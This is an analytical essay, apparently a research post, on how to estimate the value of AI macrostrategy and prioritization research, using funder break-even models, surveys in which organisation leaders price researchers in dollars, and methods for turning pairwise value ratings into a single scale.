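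The value of bringing a funder's change forward by many years also depends on when the grants help. At GiveWell's 4% discount rate, moving the same sum every year for ten years is worth about as much as moving eight years' worth today. For AI, far fewer years may count. If the grants can only help before some critical period ends in three years, research that brings a change forward by ten years gets credit for three years at most.

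T also accounts for replaceability, because each additional organization studying the same question tends to shorten the period that the first to report can claim.

### An AI safety portfolio

Nobody has published figures of this kind for AI macrostrategy, so the numbers here are invented. A funder spends $10 million a year on direct AI safety work. One more researcher has a 10% chance of moving all of it, for one year, to safety grants that do twice as much good per dollar. The researcher's work is worth

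10% × $10 million × 1 year × (1 − 1/2) = $500,000.

The baseline and expansion budgets in Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) imply that an extra year of staff time costs about $324,000. So funding the researcher for that year does more good than giving the same amount to the better safety grants. This compares prioritization research with direct AI safety work without needing to estimate how many lives either one saves.

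The margin between the two options is small. If the chance of uptake is 5%, the researcher is worth $250,000 and the safety grants are the better option. The next table shows how far each input can fall, with the others unchanged, before the two options are equally good.

| Input | Assumed | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the funder moves the money | 10% | 6.5% |
| Money moved per year | $10 million | $6.5 million |
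| Years of counterfactual credit | 1 | 0.65 (about eight months) |
| New grants compared with old | 2 times as good | 1.5 times as good |
| Chance that the move is in the right direction | 100% | 82% |

The last row covers the possibility that the researcher makes the grants worse. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the old grants were twice as good as the new ones. The loss in that case is as large as the gain in the others, so the expected value of the research falls to 75% minus 25%, or half, of $500,000. At $250,000, research is again the worse option.

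Whether to make this deduction depends on what "twice as good" means. If it is an average over everything the researcher thinks possible, including cases in which the old grants are better, the original calculation already allows for mistakes and the $500,000 needs no deduction. If it describes only the cases in which the researcher is right, the estimator has to make a deduction for the cases in which the researcher is wrong. Rethink Priorities makes this deduction in its spreadsheet, but in its simulations it instead gives the old and new programmes overlapping ranges, so the old one is sometimes better. Using both methods together would count the same mistakes twice.

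The result also depends on whether the better grants were already available. If the researcher discovered them, the easier test applies and the original value is $1 million, measured in money for the old grants. Halving the chance of uptake would still leave $500,000, well above the cost. Funding a macrostrategist who finds neglected projects can therefore be a good investment even when the chance of uptake is too low to justify funding someone who only advocates for known projects.

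The amount of money matters as much as the chance of moving it. With a $100 million portfolio, the researcher needs only a 0.65% chance of moving the money to break even. Rethink Priorities notes that larger donors are harder to engage because there are fewer of them. A large funder is also likely to have its own staff working on the same questions, which reduces the years of credit.

One of Rethink Priorities' animal welfare examples is closer to the AI case than the health examples are, because the funder's existing grants are already good. In it, a funder moves $5 million from programmes at $1.50 per DALY to programmes at $1. The research has a 30% chance of justifying the change, and the funder is 99% likely to follow it. Allowing for a 5% chance of error, the research is worth about $446,000. Rethink Priorities puts the cost at $95,000, although 2.5 people for five months at its usual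 rate would cost $189,000. The research is worth more than either figure. But if this funder were only 30% likely to act, like the one in the health examples, the value would fall to $135,000. When the improvement is small and the project is expensive, the value of the research depends heavily on a working relationship with a funder who nearly always takes the advice.

### What the model leaves out

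The model assumes that the funder responds to evidence. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many don't, and that some who accept a report's conclusion can't act on it because of how their organization works. For example, a foundation that can only spend money in one city won't move it abroad. The estimator can lower p to allow for this, but usually has no data on how much to lower it.

Switching also costs money. A funder may owe exit grants to the organizations it drops, and may need to hire staff or find someone to run the new programme. If these costs used up 10% of the money moved in the AI example, the research would be worth $400,000 instead of $500,000. Rethink Priorities leaves them out. It also assumes that maintaining a relationship with the funder takes no extra time, or that the project budget already covers that time.

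Diminishing returns are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know the marginal value of a researcher. The first projects tend to deal with the grants that are easiest to improve. As the funder's portfolio gets better, the chance of finding something better still should fall, but the model treats that chance as independent of the portfolio's quality. Its results for one project therefore don't show what the tenth project for the same funder would achieve. An exception is a field about which little is known, where a fundamental finding can change a large part of a portfolio and make further research more useful.

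Rethink Priorities treats each funder as acting alone in its model and admits that this assumption is false. Moving money to new grants achieves less than the model suggests if another funder would have supported them anyway, and more if another funder steps in to support the abandoned grants. The model also ignores the option of investing the money and giving it away later.

The model works best for reports that compare the cost-effectiveness of two programmes, which are only part of what Rethink Priorities produces. Foundational questions, such as how much to discount future benefits, fit less easily. Rethink Priorities suggests including them either by comparing all of a funder's grants before and after the finding, or by lowering the chance of uptake to reflect the further research that has to come first. A pessimist can assume that only the cost-effectiveness comparisons have value and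 add the cost of all other projects to theirs. If only one project in three was such a comparison and all projects cost the same, research in the second health example would cost $152 per DALY instead of $51.

Rethink Priorities prefers to replace single numbers with ranges and run the calculation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. This shows how widely the results vary, but the values are drawn independently, which is unrealistic. For example, if large funders are less likely to act, then high values of M should go with low values of p, and drawing them separately overstates the average amount of money moved.

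### From health to AI

In health, researchers can often measure e0 and e1, though imperfectly. After a trial of a programme to encourage migration, GiveWell's estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness roughly halved. Without the trial, GiveWell would probably have directed $5 million a year to the programme. An outsider can check that calculation and argue about the size of the effect.

No comparable trial exists for preventing an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving says that its methods for estimating cost-effectiveness are most developed in global health and wellbeing. Clatterbuck (2024), *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on Rethink Priorities' work, takes its estimates of the good done per dollar from surveys of researchers. These researchers typically estimate that an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point)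 of existential risk per $1 billion, a hundredfold range. Even the upper end, 0.0001 percentage points per $1 million, is a tenth of the lowest figure derived earlier from Wiblin's inputs for AI safety.

This uncertainty matters less for the break-even rule because the rule uses only the ratio of e0 to e1, so any error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out. A funder who overestimates the risk of an AI catastrophe tenfold will overestimate the value of all its safety grants tenfold and may still rank them correctly. The rule depends instead on whether people can tell better safety grants from worse ones.

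That is still a lot to ask. Rethink Priorities gave itself a 99% chance of getting the direction right when it compared $20,000 with $250 per DALY, and 95% when it compared $1.50 with $1. Suppose someone estimates that one set of AI grants is twice as good as another, and that the estimate for each set has a 90% chance of being within about a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that the supposedly worse grants are better. Moving money to the worse grants would probably do less harm on average than moving it to the better ones would do good, but a one-in-four chance of error is plausible for AI grants like these.

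Grants may also do harm. In one of Clatterbuck's scenarios, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the risk at all, and if it does, a 55% chance of reducing it. That is an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of making things worse, though she assumes that the harm would be smaller than the benefit. Under these assumptions, research that helps a funder avoid harmful projects could be very valuable, because the funder would both prevent harm and have the money to spend on projects that help. But if it is this hard to predict whether a project will help, researchers may not be able to give that advice reliably.

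In November 2023, Rethink Priorities added its model of research to a larger tool for comparing causes. The tool treats the cost of research as money taken away from direct work, much as the break-even rule does. Its research module covers health and animal welfare but not existential risk, which appears only in the module for direct work. When that module included a long future, 150,000 random draws were not enough to determine whether the average effect of a risk-reduction project was positive or negative, and the average stabilized only after billions of draws. Such results are a poor starting point for estimating how much better one AI grant is than another.

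By 2026 the organization was advising donors on how to divide money between funds for different causes. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says its assumptions about how much particular projects reduce extinction risk are uncertain. It also leaves out "meta" causes that aim to improve giving decisions, and lists cause prioritization research among the areas Rethink Priorities may investigate later.

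Applying the model to AI also changes who has to act. Macrostrategists often want to influence AI companies and governments, whose decisions may matter much more than any grant. Rethink Priorities notes that the same arithmetic works for a charity that changes its programme, and in principle it could also work for a company that adopts a safeguard. M would then have to be the value of the company's decision instead of a sum in a budget, and researchers would have to estimate that value too.

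### A forecast and its later assessment

Researchers can partly check forecasts of research value against what finished projects produced. Lieder, Gainsburg and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Predicting the cost-effectiveness of future R&D projects and academic research*. They chose the psychologist Rachel Baumsteiger's project to develop an online programme that encourages people to help others, and asked what someone could have predicted before she began.

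They used 30 results from earlier programmes to predict a small effect on helpful behaviour, about a quarter of a standard deviation, that would halve in around 500 days. They estimated a development cost of $340,000 from grants for similar projects. They put the expected value at 35 WELLBYs per dollar, where a WELLBY is a unit of wellbeing used much like a DALY. They thought it more likely than not that such a project would produce nothing of value, and nearly all of the expected value came from the chance of a big success.

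Lieder and colleagues assessed the finished project at 7.5 WELLBYs per dollar, so the forecast was about 4.7 times too high. They consider the forecast surprisingly accurate. By either figure, the project was far more cost-effective than the best health charities, and a funder would have made the same decision with the forecast as with the assessment.

The forecast was less accurate for benefit and cost separately than for benefit per dollar. It predicted a benefit of 8 million WELLBYs, 25 times the assessed 320,000, and a cost eight times the actual $43,000. These errors partly cancelled because the benefit is divided by the cost. The forecast also seems to contain a unit error. It gives the benefit as 270 million hours of happiness too, but that is only about 260,000 WELLBYs at the assessment's rate of about 1,000 hours per WELLBY. With that figure, the forecast would have been less than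 one WELLBY per dollar, too low by a factor of nearly ten.

The 7.5 is itself the output of a model. The team estimated how much good the programme would do if philanthropists funded it on a large scale, and assumed they would fund it if it proved better than the alternatives. On that assumption, the project was about 140 times as cost-effective as donating to StrongMinds, a mental health charity. With a 10% chance that donors respond to the evidence, it was 4.4 times as cost-effective. The team also thought a proper trial would most likely show the programme to be worse than the best existing charities, which would reduce the project's value almost to zero. The comparison therefore tests predictions about a programme's effects and costs, but not the prediction that a funder will act, and the AI example depends just as heavily on that prediction.

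## Surveys that put a dollar value on a researcher

People who run research organizations have to decide what a researcher is worth to them, so another way to get an estimate is to ask them for a price. The price then has to cover everything that the earlier models break into steps, from the quality of the research to its uptake. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders of organizations connected with effective altruism to price an AI strategy researcher and a technical safety researcher in the same question. ("AI strategy" at the time meant roughly what people now call AI macrostrategy, along with some research on AI governance.)

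### What Open Philanthropy should pay

80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports answers from 37 people, about two-thirds of those invited. Most filled in the survey at the EA Leaders Forum in Oakland in June 2018. Four of the 37 worked at Open Philanthropy, three at 80,000 Hours, two each at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, and one each at OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

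The question was how much Open Philanthropy should "be willing to pay today to immediately add someone to the community" who could get a particular kind of job. For strategy, this was a job on a research team at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Future of Humanity Institute, and for technical safety, a job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. Eighteen people answered, the fewest for any question in the survey.

| Person added | Mean | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
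|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI strategy researcher | $3.95 million | $190,000 | $1.43 million | $10 million |
| AI technical safety researcher | $3.29 million | $350,000 | $2.5 million | $8.2 million |
| Senior US government security staffer working on AI | $11.83 million | $450,000 | $2.5 million | $21.5 million |
| Policy researcher on biological risks | $1.6 million | $250,000 | $950,000 | $3.8 million |
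| China specialist | $2.13 million | $70,000 | $1 million | $5.9 million |

(The government row has no label in the published table, but its position matches the order of the question.)

The mean value given for the strategist is 20% higher than for the technical researcher, but the median is 75% higher for the technical researcher.

The two differ because a few people priced the strategist very highly while most did not. The lower nine answers cannot have averaged more than the median of $1.43 million, so they account for at most $13 million of the $71 million total. The upper nine therefore account for at least 82%, whereas the upper half's share for technical safety could be as low as 62%. Answers for the strategist were also more spread out, with a lower 10th percentile and a higher 90th. The pattern is even clearer for the government staffer, who has the same median as the technical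 researcher but a mean 3.6 times as high.

With only 18 answers, a single respondent can determine which mean is higher. The means differ by $660,000, which comes to about $12 million across all the answers. One respondent who wrote $20 million for the strategist instead of $8 million would account for the whole difference.

An outlier had also raised the mean a year earlier, in answers to a different question. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), organizations put a dollar value on losing their most recent senior hire for three years. The mean was $7.6 million, or $3.6 million without the outlier, and the median was $1 million. With 24 respondents, the outlier must have been about $100 million. Weighting the answers by organization size increased its effect, and removing it cut the weighted mean from $12.8 million to $4.1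 million.

### Mean or median

The mean is the right summary when the survey answers describe different hires and a funder will get all of them. If one organization's hire is worth $10 million and nine others' are worth $500,000 each, a programme that recruits all ten produces $14.5 million of value. Multiplying the mean of $1.45 million by ten gives that total, while multiplying the median of $500,000 by ten gives only $5 million.

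But in the 2018 question, all respondents were valuing the same hypothetical person, so their answers differ because of disagreement or confusion. The mean still makes sense for readers who think each respondent is equally likely to be right, but less so for those who suspect that the highest answers came from haste or a misreading of the question, because those answers raise the mean a lot.

A strategy researcher may change the direction of a whole field or achieve nothing. Each respondent's price should already allow for this, since a fair price for a gamble is an average over its good and bad outcomes. Uneven results are therefore a reason for every respondent's price to be higher, which would raise the median too, so they don't justify using the mean instead.

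The median probably reflects this group's beliefs better, and it was higher for the technical researcher. Because the same people valued both researchers, it would be better still to know how many valued the strategist more. That number is unpublished, and 80,000 Hours cannot release the individual answers for privacy reasons.

### What the money would otherwise have bought

80,000 Hours finds the prices hard to interpret because they depend on what Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. Some respondents may have assumed the money would come out of that year's grants for effective altruism and the long-term future. Others may have been thinking of Open Philanthropy's "last dollar", which might go to global health thirty years later.

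Leaders in the survey also compared four donation funds, and their median answers imply that a dollar to the Long-Term Future Fund did about 33 times as much good as a dollar to the Global Development Fund. Two people could therefore agree on a strategist's value and still give prices of $300,000 and $10 million if they had different funds in mind. That gap covers most of the range in the table.

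A respondent who had low-value dollars in mind would raise both prices by the same factor, so the ratio between them would still be informative, but the mean across respondents would be less so. Suppose nine people price the strategist at $1 million and the technical researcher at $2 million, and a tenth, thinking of much less valuable dollars, prices them at $30 million and $20 million respectively. The strategist then has the higher mean ($3.9 million against $3.8 million), although nine of the ten people rank the technical researcher first. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is much like the real one.

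The prices are also for a whole career. Spread evenly over 20 years, the medians come to about $72,000 a year for the strategist and $125,000 for the technical researcher, presumably on top of salary. But the leaders seem to have valued work in the near future far more than later work. The median respondent would have accepted two equally good hires two years later instead of one now, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, the first three years account for nearly two-thirds of the value of a long career. 80,000 Hours has serious doubts about the discount rates too, and some respondents misunderstood that question.

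Many respondents answered quickly and without analysis, although some had presumably thought about these issues for years. On other questions, some considered only the benefit to their own organization, when 80,000 Hours had meant the benefit to the world. The respondents were also not neutral about the subject. By 80,000 Hours' count, ten worked on the long-term future, eight on "meta-research" and seven on building the movement. This is a good reason to doubt that outsiders would pay such prices, though it is less clear which of the two researchers this bias would favour.

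None of the surveys put a dollar value on a global priorities researcher. The closest evidence is two comments from respondents who could propose a new donation fund. One proposed a fund for prioritization research and shallow investigations of new areas, and considered $1,000 given to it as good as $1,000 given to the EA Community Fund. Another proposed "priorities research" and considered $800 given to it as good as $1,000 given to the Community Fund. If both shared the median view that the Long-Term Future Fund was 1.67 times as cost-effective as the Community Fund, they thought prioritization research was about 60% and 75% as cost-effective as the Long-Term Future Fund, respectively. Their ratings of that fund are private, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

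### Why employers who value hires so highly hire slowly

The 2018 survey also asked leaders how much money would make up for a typical recent hire having to stop working, for their organization or anyone else, for three years. The median was $3 million for a senior hire and $450,000 for a junior one, and nine of the 27 people who answered wanted at least $10 million for the senior hire. Many of these hires were not researchers; typical roles included director of operations, events organiser and web developer. The answers are still relevant because anything that led leaders to overvalue their own staff could also have led them to overvalue strategists and safety researchers.

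Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum found the figures hard to believe. An employer who would give up $3 million to keep one person should be trying hard to hire more, but the same organizations hired slowly and turned away applicants who looked qualified.

80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018). It accepted that the answers might be wrong, but offered another explanation. Respondents had valued people they had already found, trained and learned to trust, whereas the next hire will take up senior staff time and may not work out. An organization with fewer than 30 staff can also absorb only a few newcomers a year, so it may value its best applicant very highly and still have no room for the fifth best.

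A commenter called Alex accepted most of this but thought it made the figures less useful. Alex argued that when someone with a job offer is deciding whether to earn money and donate it instead, the organization has borne the cost of evaluating them, but not of training them or building trust. Those remaining costs are a reason to donate, because a donor does not impose them. 80,000 Hours replied that about half the costs have already been incurred when the offer is made, and that using donations to hire new staff involves the same costs. Alex doubted that organizations would spend extra money on hiring, since lack of money was not what limited them.

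80,000 Hours then gave the example of an organization that spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value, where one more hire would add $1 million. The hire would raise the organization's impact by only 10%, so its managers might have more important things to do, but the hire would still be worth $1 million. Alex replied that the value of the managers' time has to be subtracted from that figure. If they could have produced $950,000 of value in the time the hire takes up, the hire adds only $50,000. If the organization already divides its time well between hiring and everything else, the marginal hire adds roughly nothing.

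80,000 Hours broadly agreed with this, but objected that once people count all opportunity costs, every action except the very best has a value of zero or less. It also doubted that hiring costs were the main reason for the high figures. The person who wrote the survey question conceded that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake. He had asked about them because people can judge someone they already know more reliably than they can forecast how the next search will go.

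Alex's accounting is the right one for estimating marginal value. It lowers the dollar value of both kinds of researcher, most of all those who need a lot of supervision, possibly including junior strategists. In a 2019 survey by the Centre for Effective Altruism, one leader said that their organization could hire more researchers if it could offer better supervision and guidance on research priorities. Where few senior people can give that guidance, each newcomer takes up some of the field's scarcest labour.

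In May 2019, 80,000 Hours revisited the possible explanations in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* and considered it "pretty likely" that the estimates were mistaken. Most respondents had spent only a couple of minutes on the question. They may have wanted their organizations to look good, and losing a colleague is easier to picture than all the ways of adjusting to the loss. They may also have been biased toward low estimates, since a leader who puts a very high dollar value on staff is also telling donors that their money achieves little.

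Another explanation is that some organizations could raise money whenever they needed it, so their prices may reflect easy access to funding more than the employee's value. Some evidence suggests that this is not the full explanation. In the 2018 survey, six people at organizations working on global poverty or animal welfare gave a median of $275,000 for a senior hire and $37,500 for a junior one, less than a tenth of the main group's medians. But staff at such organizations reported about the same shortage of funding as the main group, once the two scales are aligned. The samples are so small that the difference in prices may be due to who happened to answer.

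Real differences between applicants could also produce high prices. In an example from 80,000 Hours, each hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. One candidate would produce $150,000 of value a year, another $110,000 and a third $100,000. After subtracting the management time, they would add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate would produce only 36% more than the second, but would be worth five times as much to the organization.

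80,000 Hours eventually advised people not to rely on the numbers when making career decisions. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the respondent either a new applicant or a sum of money for any organizations they choose. The applicant is better than the next-best candidate by as much as the last hire seemed to be. This question would have made respondents think about a future hire, count only that person's advantage over the runner-up, and consider a good use for the money.

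### The first choice and the runner-up

Subtracting the runner-up's value from the first choice's is a way to measure replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the job nearly as well. Rethink Priorities did this in a 2024 survey of 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run organizations and projects that support effective altruism. Respondents imagined a typical hiring round and put a dollar value on losing their first choice, both if the second choice took the job and if nobody did. They also put a dollar value on a person of the same potential joining the community for life. The mean answers were as follows:

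| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice instead of second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| First choice instead of an unfilled post | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| Person of similar lifetime potential joins the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

In both columns, the first figure is about a third of the second. The runner-up would therefore have supplied about two-thirds of the value, and an estimator who credits the successful applicant with all of it will overstate that person's difference to the organization about threefold. The one-third share is close to the 30% that Hazem assumed, purely on judgement, for a new safety researcher. The share is even smaller in individual answers. The median respondent valued filling a junior post about five times as much as getting the first choice over the second, and a senior post about four times as much, which leaves only 20–25% of the value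 for the first choice.

These figures describe the loss to one organization. The loss to the world also depends on what the runner-up does after being turned down. Suppose the first choice would do $300,000 of good in the job and the runner-up $200,000. If the runner-up finds equally valuable work elsewhere that nobody else would have done, the first choice adds the full $300,000, because the runner-up still does $200,000 of good. If the runner-up does nothing of comparable value, the first choice adds only $100,000. Usually the runner-up will take a job that another person would have filled, and the same calculation then applies to that job.

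In the 2018 dispute, one commenter warned that frustrated applicants were close to leaving the pool, and another described a 23-year-old consultant who leaves a promising career and becomes a "perennial applicant" for jobs in effective altruism.

The discount may be quite different for strategy researchers, and it probably depends on seniority. Junior strategists may be easy to replace. In the 2018 thread on 80000_Hours' post, one commenter suggested that good generalist researchers may be as rare as good technical safety researchers, but that fewer people can rule themselves out of generalist work. That would mean more applicants for each post. Rejected strategists may also have fewer alternatives, since only a handful of organizations do macrostrategy, while someone who narrowly misses a technical safety job can apply to AI companies, universities and nonprofits. If so, the runner-up for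 a strategy job is more likely to leave the field, and adding one more junior strategist is worth little more than the difference between the two candidates.

Senior people do seem to be scarce. One respondent to the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 survey described an organization that was "extremely limited" by the number of people who could work out what to do at a high level and contribute to its overall direction. If nobody else could do the job, the organization would leave the post empty, so the higher of the two prices applies, with no discount for a runner-up. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in its skill ratings, where leadership and strategy came top at 6.8 out of 7 and philosophical training came last at 3.0. "Strategy" here probably meant running an organization more than studying the future of AI, but the low rating for philosophy is relevant to global priorities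 research, which relies on it heavily. Philosophy had also come last in 2018, when nobody listed it among the skills that effective altruism as a whole most needed.

If the 2018 respondents ignored replaceability, and a third of each researcher's value remains after allowing for it, the medians would fall to about $480,000 for the strategist and $830,000 for the technical researcher. For the two to be equal, about 58% of the strategist's value would have to remain, against 33% for the technical researcher, which is plausible for an unusual senior strategist but unlikely for a typical junior one. But since the 2018 question was about adding someone to the community, some respondents may already have considered who would be displaced, in which case this adjustment would deduct too much.

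The discount covers only the job, and someone at another organization might have answered the strategist's question a little later anyway. An estimate therefore also needs to include the years of counterfactual credit described earlier.

Rethink Priorities urges caution with the 2024 figures. Answers to each question typically spanned two to three orders of magnitude. Some of that spread reflects real differences in what a hire is worth to each organization, so Rethink Priorities prefers the mean for estimating the total value of recruiting. But respondents found these questions especially hard and had half an hour for the whole survey. Two later commented that they had felt rushed. One of the survey's authors replied that leaders have given very high values under several wordings over the years, and guessed that if the values are misleading, something like social desirability is a more likely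 cause than confusion. The organizers had also chosen attendees with decisions about branding and funding in mind, so the one-third discount comes mostly from organizations that do neither macrostrategy nor technical safety research.

### Prices since 2018

The 2018 dollar values for the two kinds of researcher are out of date. The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the three employers the survey named for strategists, closed in 2024, and both fields have changed a great deal. No later survey seems to have put a separate dollar value on strategy researchers.

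The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2019 survey covered scarce skills, obstacles to the community's work and how to divide resources between causes. In 2023, Michel Justen, Ollie Base and Angelina Li of the centre asked AI safety experts which groups the field most needed to reach, and 19 answered. Information security experts ranked first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. Governance and technical experts gave similar answers, but neither group put a dollar value on anyone. The 2024 survey valued hires in dollars by seniority but not by type of work. Others have since valued researchers relative to other researchers instead of in dollars.

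One later estimate does cover people who do something like prioritization research, but it is a single author's judgement. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) names three roles that the movement particularly needed: researchers who can find new causes or other ways to spend money on a large scale, people who can run big projects, and grantmakers who can evaluate them. Its author would typically choose one more person who was a good fit for such a role over a donor giving $3 million a year, and often over one giving more than $10 million a year. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and machine learning engineers, the range was $400,000 to $4 million a year.

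Comparing the low ends of those ranges with each other, and then the high ends, the person who finds a new cause is worth 2.5 to 7.5 times as much as someone in a supporting role. This gap is between leaders and supporting staff. It does not show that strategy research is worth more than technical work, because the higher group also includes people able to lead an AI research lab. The dollar values assume that the person succeeds, so the author multiplies them by the chance of success. Someone with a one in ten chance of reaching the $3 million level has an expected value of $300,000 a year.

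Even the lowest of the leadership prices, $3 million a year, is far above the 2018 figures, which were for a single payment. This is partly because money had become plentiful. The same article estimates that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, and argues that this had grown faster than the number of people able to spend it well. More than a third of it, $16.5 billion, was the expected giving of the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The 2021 prices depended on money being plentiful relative to people, and that changed within days when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

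## Ratings of research and grants against each other

Some evaluators avoid dollars and ask how many times more valuable one item is than another, because the dollar value someone puts on a researcher depends on what else the money could buy. An evaluator can then say that a strategy report is worth three technical papers without deciding whose dollars to measure in or how many lives either would save.

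As in the funder model, a mistake about the stakes cancels out if it affects both items equally, but not when a rater compares an AI paper with a malaria paper.

### One technical researcher as the unit

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in alignment, and especially in AI grantmaking, to value things in units of one extra technical alignment researcher, meaning a typical graduate of a programme like MATS, which trains people for AI safety research. He didn't use dollars because he wanted to survey people who managed very different sums, and he had no good way to define "a dollar" for all of them. He received 61 responses and kept 50, mostly dropping people who had failed a comprehension question. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI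 safety grants, so many of the 50 probably had other kinds of experience.

One of the items was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that a researcher was worth $125,000, a twentieth of the median price that leaders gave for a technical safety researcher in 2018. Commenters worked out what the medians implied about other items, and their ratios give these values:

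| Item | Worth in technical researchers | Worth at $125,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Typical AI policy person | 0.7 | $87,000 |
| AI journalist | 1.2 | $150,000 |
| Good maker of explanatory videos | 2 | $250,000 |
| Technical AI academic | 5 | $625,000 |
| Extraordinary AI policy person | 15 | $1.9 million |
| US AI policy better by 5 percentage points | 65 | $8.1 million |

None of the items that Alexander and his commenters discuss is a strategy researcher. The closest are the two policy people, whose values differ about twentyfold. A strategist would be worth less than a technical researcher if they resembled the typical policy person, but 15 if they resembled the extraordinary one, so the survey can't be used to rank strategy against technical research.

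The value for US policy drew the strongest objection. A commenter found it wildly implausible that improving the policy of a government with power over all the leading AI companies was worth only 13 academics. Alexander mostly agreed, but noted that the best AI think tanks seemed influential and were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million, so perhaps $8 million could buy such an improvement. Alexander's question sheet defined the improvement as moving the middle of the range of possible policies from the 50th to the 55th percentile, judged by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. Its value therefore depends on how different the respondent thinks those two percentiles are. One commenter saw little difference and would probably have chosen the videos.

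Another commenter thought neither policy person was a fair match for the technical researcher, since one was far less qualified and the other far more. The commenter would value someone who knows how government works, but has no special connections, above ten of the less qualified policy people, which is more than seven technical researchers on the survey's scale. They also doubted that anyone could value an "extraordinary" technical researcher, because people who fit that description might differ in impact by a factor of ten thousand.

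Commenters also disputed the unit itself. One who was involved in running MATS noted that $100,000, Alexander's rounded figure for a researcher, was four to five times what it cost to add one person to a cohort. That makes MATS look like good value, but Alexander had asked about a typical graduate, and a donor's money pays for the marginal one. A second commenter argued that the marginal graduate is worse than the typical one, and that most participants have already studied for many hours and used other institutions that somebody had to pay for. The first replied that applicants can't be ranked in a single order, because mentors choose by their own criteria and rarely want the same people, and that one more place may make room for another mentor. On this view the marginal graduate is only slightly worse than the typical one, but neither commenter offered data comparing graduates' later work.

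### From ratios to one scale

Alexander's respondents compared each item with the same unit, so their answers had little chance to contradict each other. If raters also compare the items with one another, contradictions appear, and their size gives some idea of how much to trust the answers.

Suppose a rater says that a strategy report is 10 times as valuable as a blog post, and that a new safety technique is 8 times as valuable as the report. These ratings imply that the technique is 80 times as valuable as the blog post, but when asked to compare the two directly, the rater says it is only 10 times as valuable.

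Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, deals with this by choosing a reference item and tracing every chain of comparisons from each other item to it. He uses only chains that move steadily up or steadily down in value, multiplies the ratios along each one, and takes the geometric mean of the products. If the blog post is the reference, two chains connect the technique to it, one giving 80 and the other 10, so the technique is worth √(80 × 10), or about 28 blog posts. The report has only one chain, so its value stays at 10 blog posts.

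One drawback is that the numbers depend on which item is the reference. If the rater uses the report as the reference instead, the technique is worth 8 reports and the blog post is worth a tenth of a report, so the technique is still worth 80 blog posts.

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, uses linear regression, which does not have this problem. He gives each item a value on a logarithmic scale, b, and assumes that

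ln(stated ratio of item i to item j) = b_i − b_j + error.

The regression picks the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. The rater's three answers are inconsistent by a factor of 8, and the regression spreads this evenly, so that each answer changes by a factor of 2:

| Comparison | Rater's answer | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Report to blog post | 10 | 5 |
| Technique to report | 8 | 4 |
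| Technique to blog post | 10 | 20 |

The numbers in the last column are now consistent, since 5 × 4 = 20. The method works whenever the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. The typical size of the errors measures the rater's inconsistency.

Ratios from several raters are also hard to combine. If one rater says that A is worth 100 times as much as B and another says it is worth a hundredth as much, the geometric mean makes A and B equal in value. A donor who thinks each rater is equally likely to be right might prefer an ordinary average. But averaging the ratios of A to B makes A worth about 50 times as much as B, while averaging the ratios of B to A makes B worth about 50 times as much as A. To get a sensible expected value, the donor needs both raters' values in some fixed unit, such as lives or percentage points of risk, which the ratios were supposed to make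 unnecessary.

### Fifteen pieces of research

Sempere asked six researchers he respected to try his method: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 works, ranging from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. The reference item was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how a measure can stop being useful once someone optimizes for it.

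The app that collected the answers prevented circular rankings (A above B, B above C and C above A), but it could not keep the ratios consistent. One chain of Yagudin's answers implied that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but his direct comparison of the two gave 33. For one pair of items, Leech's answers gave a ratio of 10 through one chain of comparisons and 50,000 through another.

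Moss later reanalysed the data. For five of the raters, answers typically differed from the rater's own fitted scale by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's differed by a factor of 9, although Sempere had described him as generally consistent and attributed this to a special effort. Without four of his 36 answers, Leech was about as consistent as the others.

The raters disagreed most about how much research varies in value. By Sempere's method, Moorhouse's most valuable item was worth about 10^5 times his least valuable, while Leech's was worth more than 10^12 times his. When a commenter cited an argument that charities within a field differ by less than a factor of about five, Leech defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a stub of a wiki page. He argued that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times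 less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Moss's regression on Leech's own answers gives a gap of only about seven orders of magnitude.

Moss gives Leech's values in full, including those for work on strategy and prioritization. The figures here are approximate because Moss rounds the logarithms.

| Work | Value to Leech (Goodhart paper = 1) |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 1,100 |
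| The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda | 20 |
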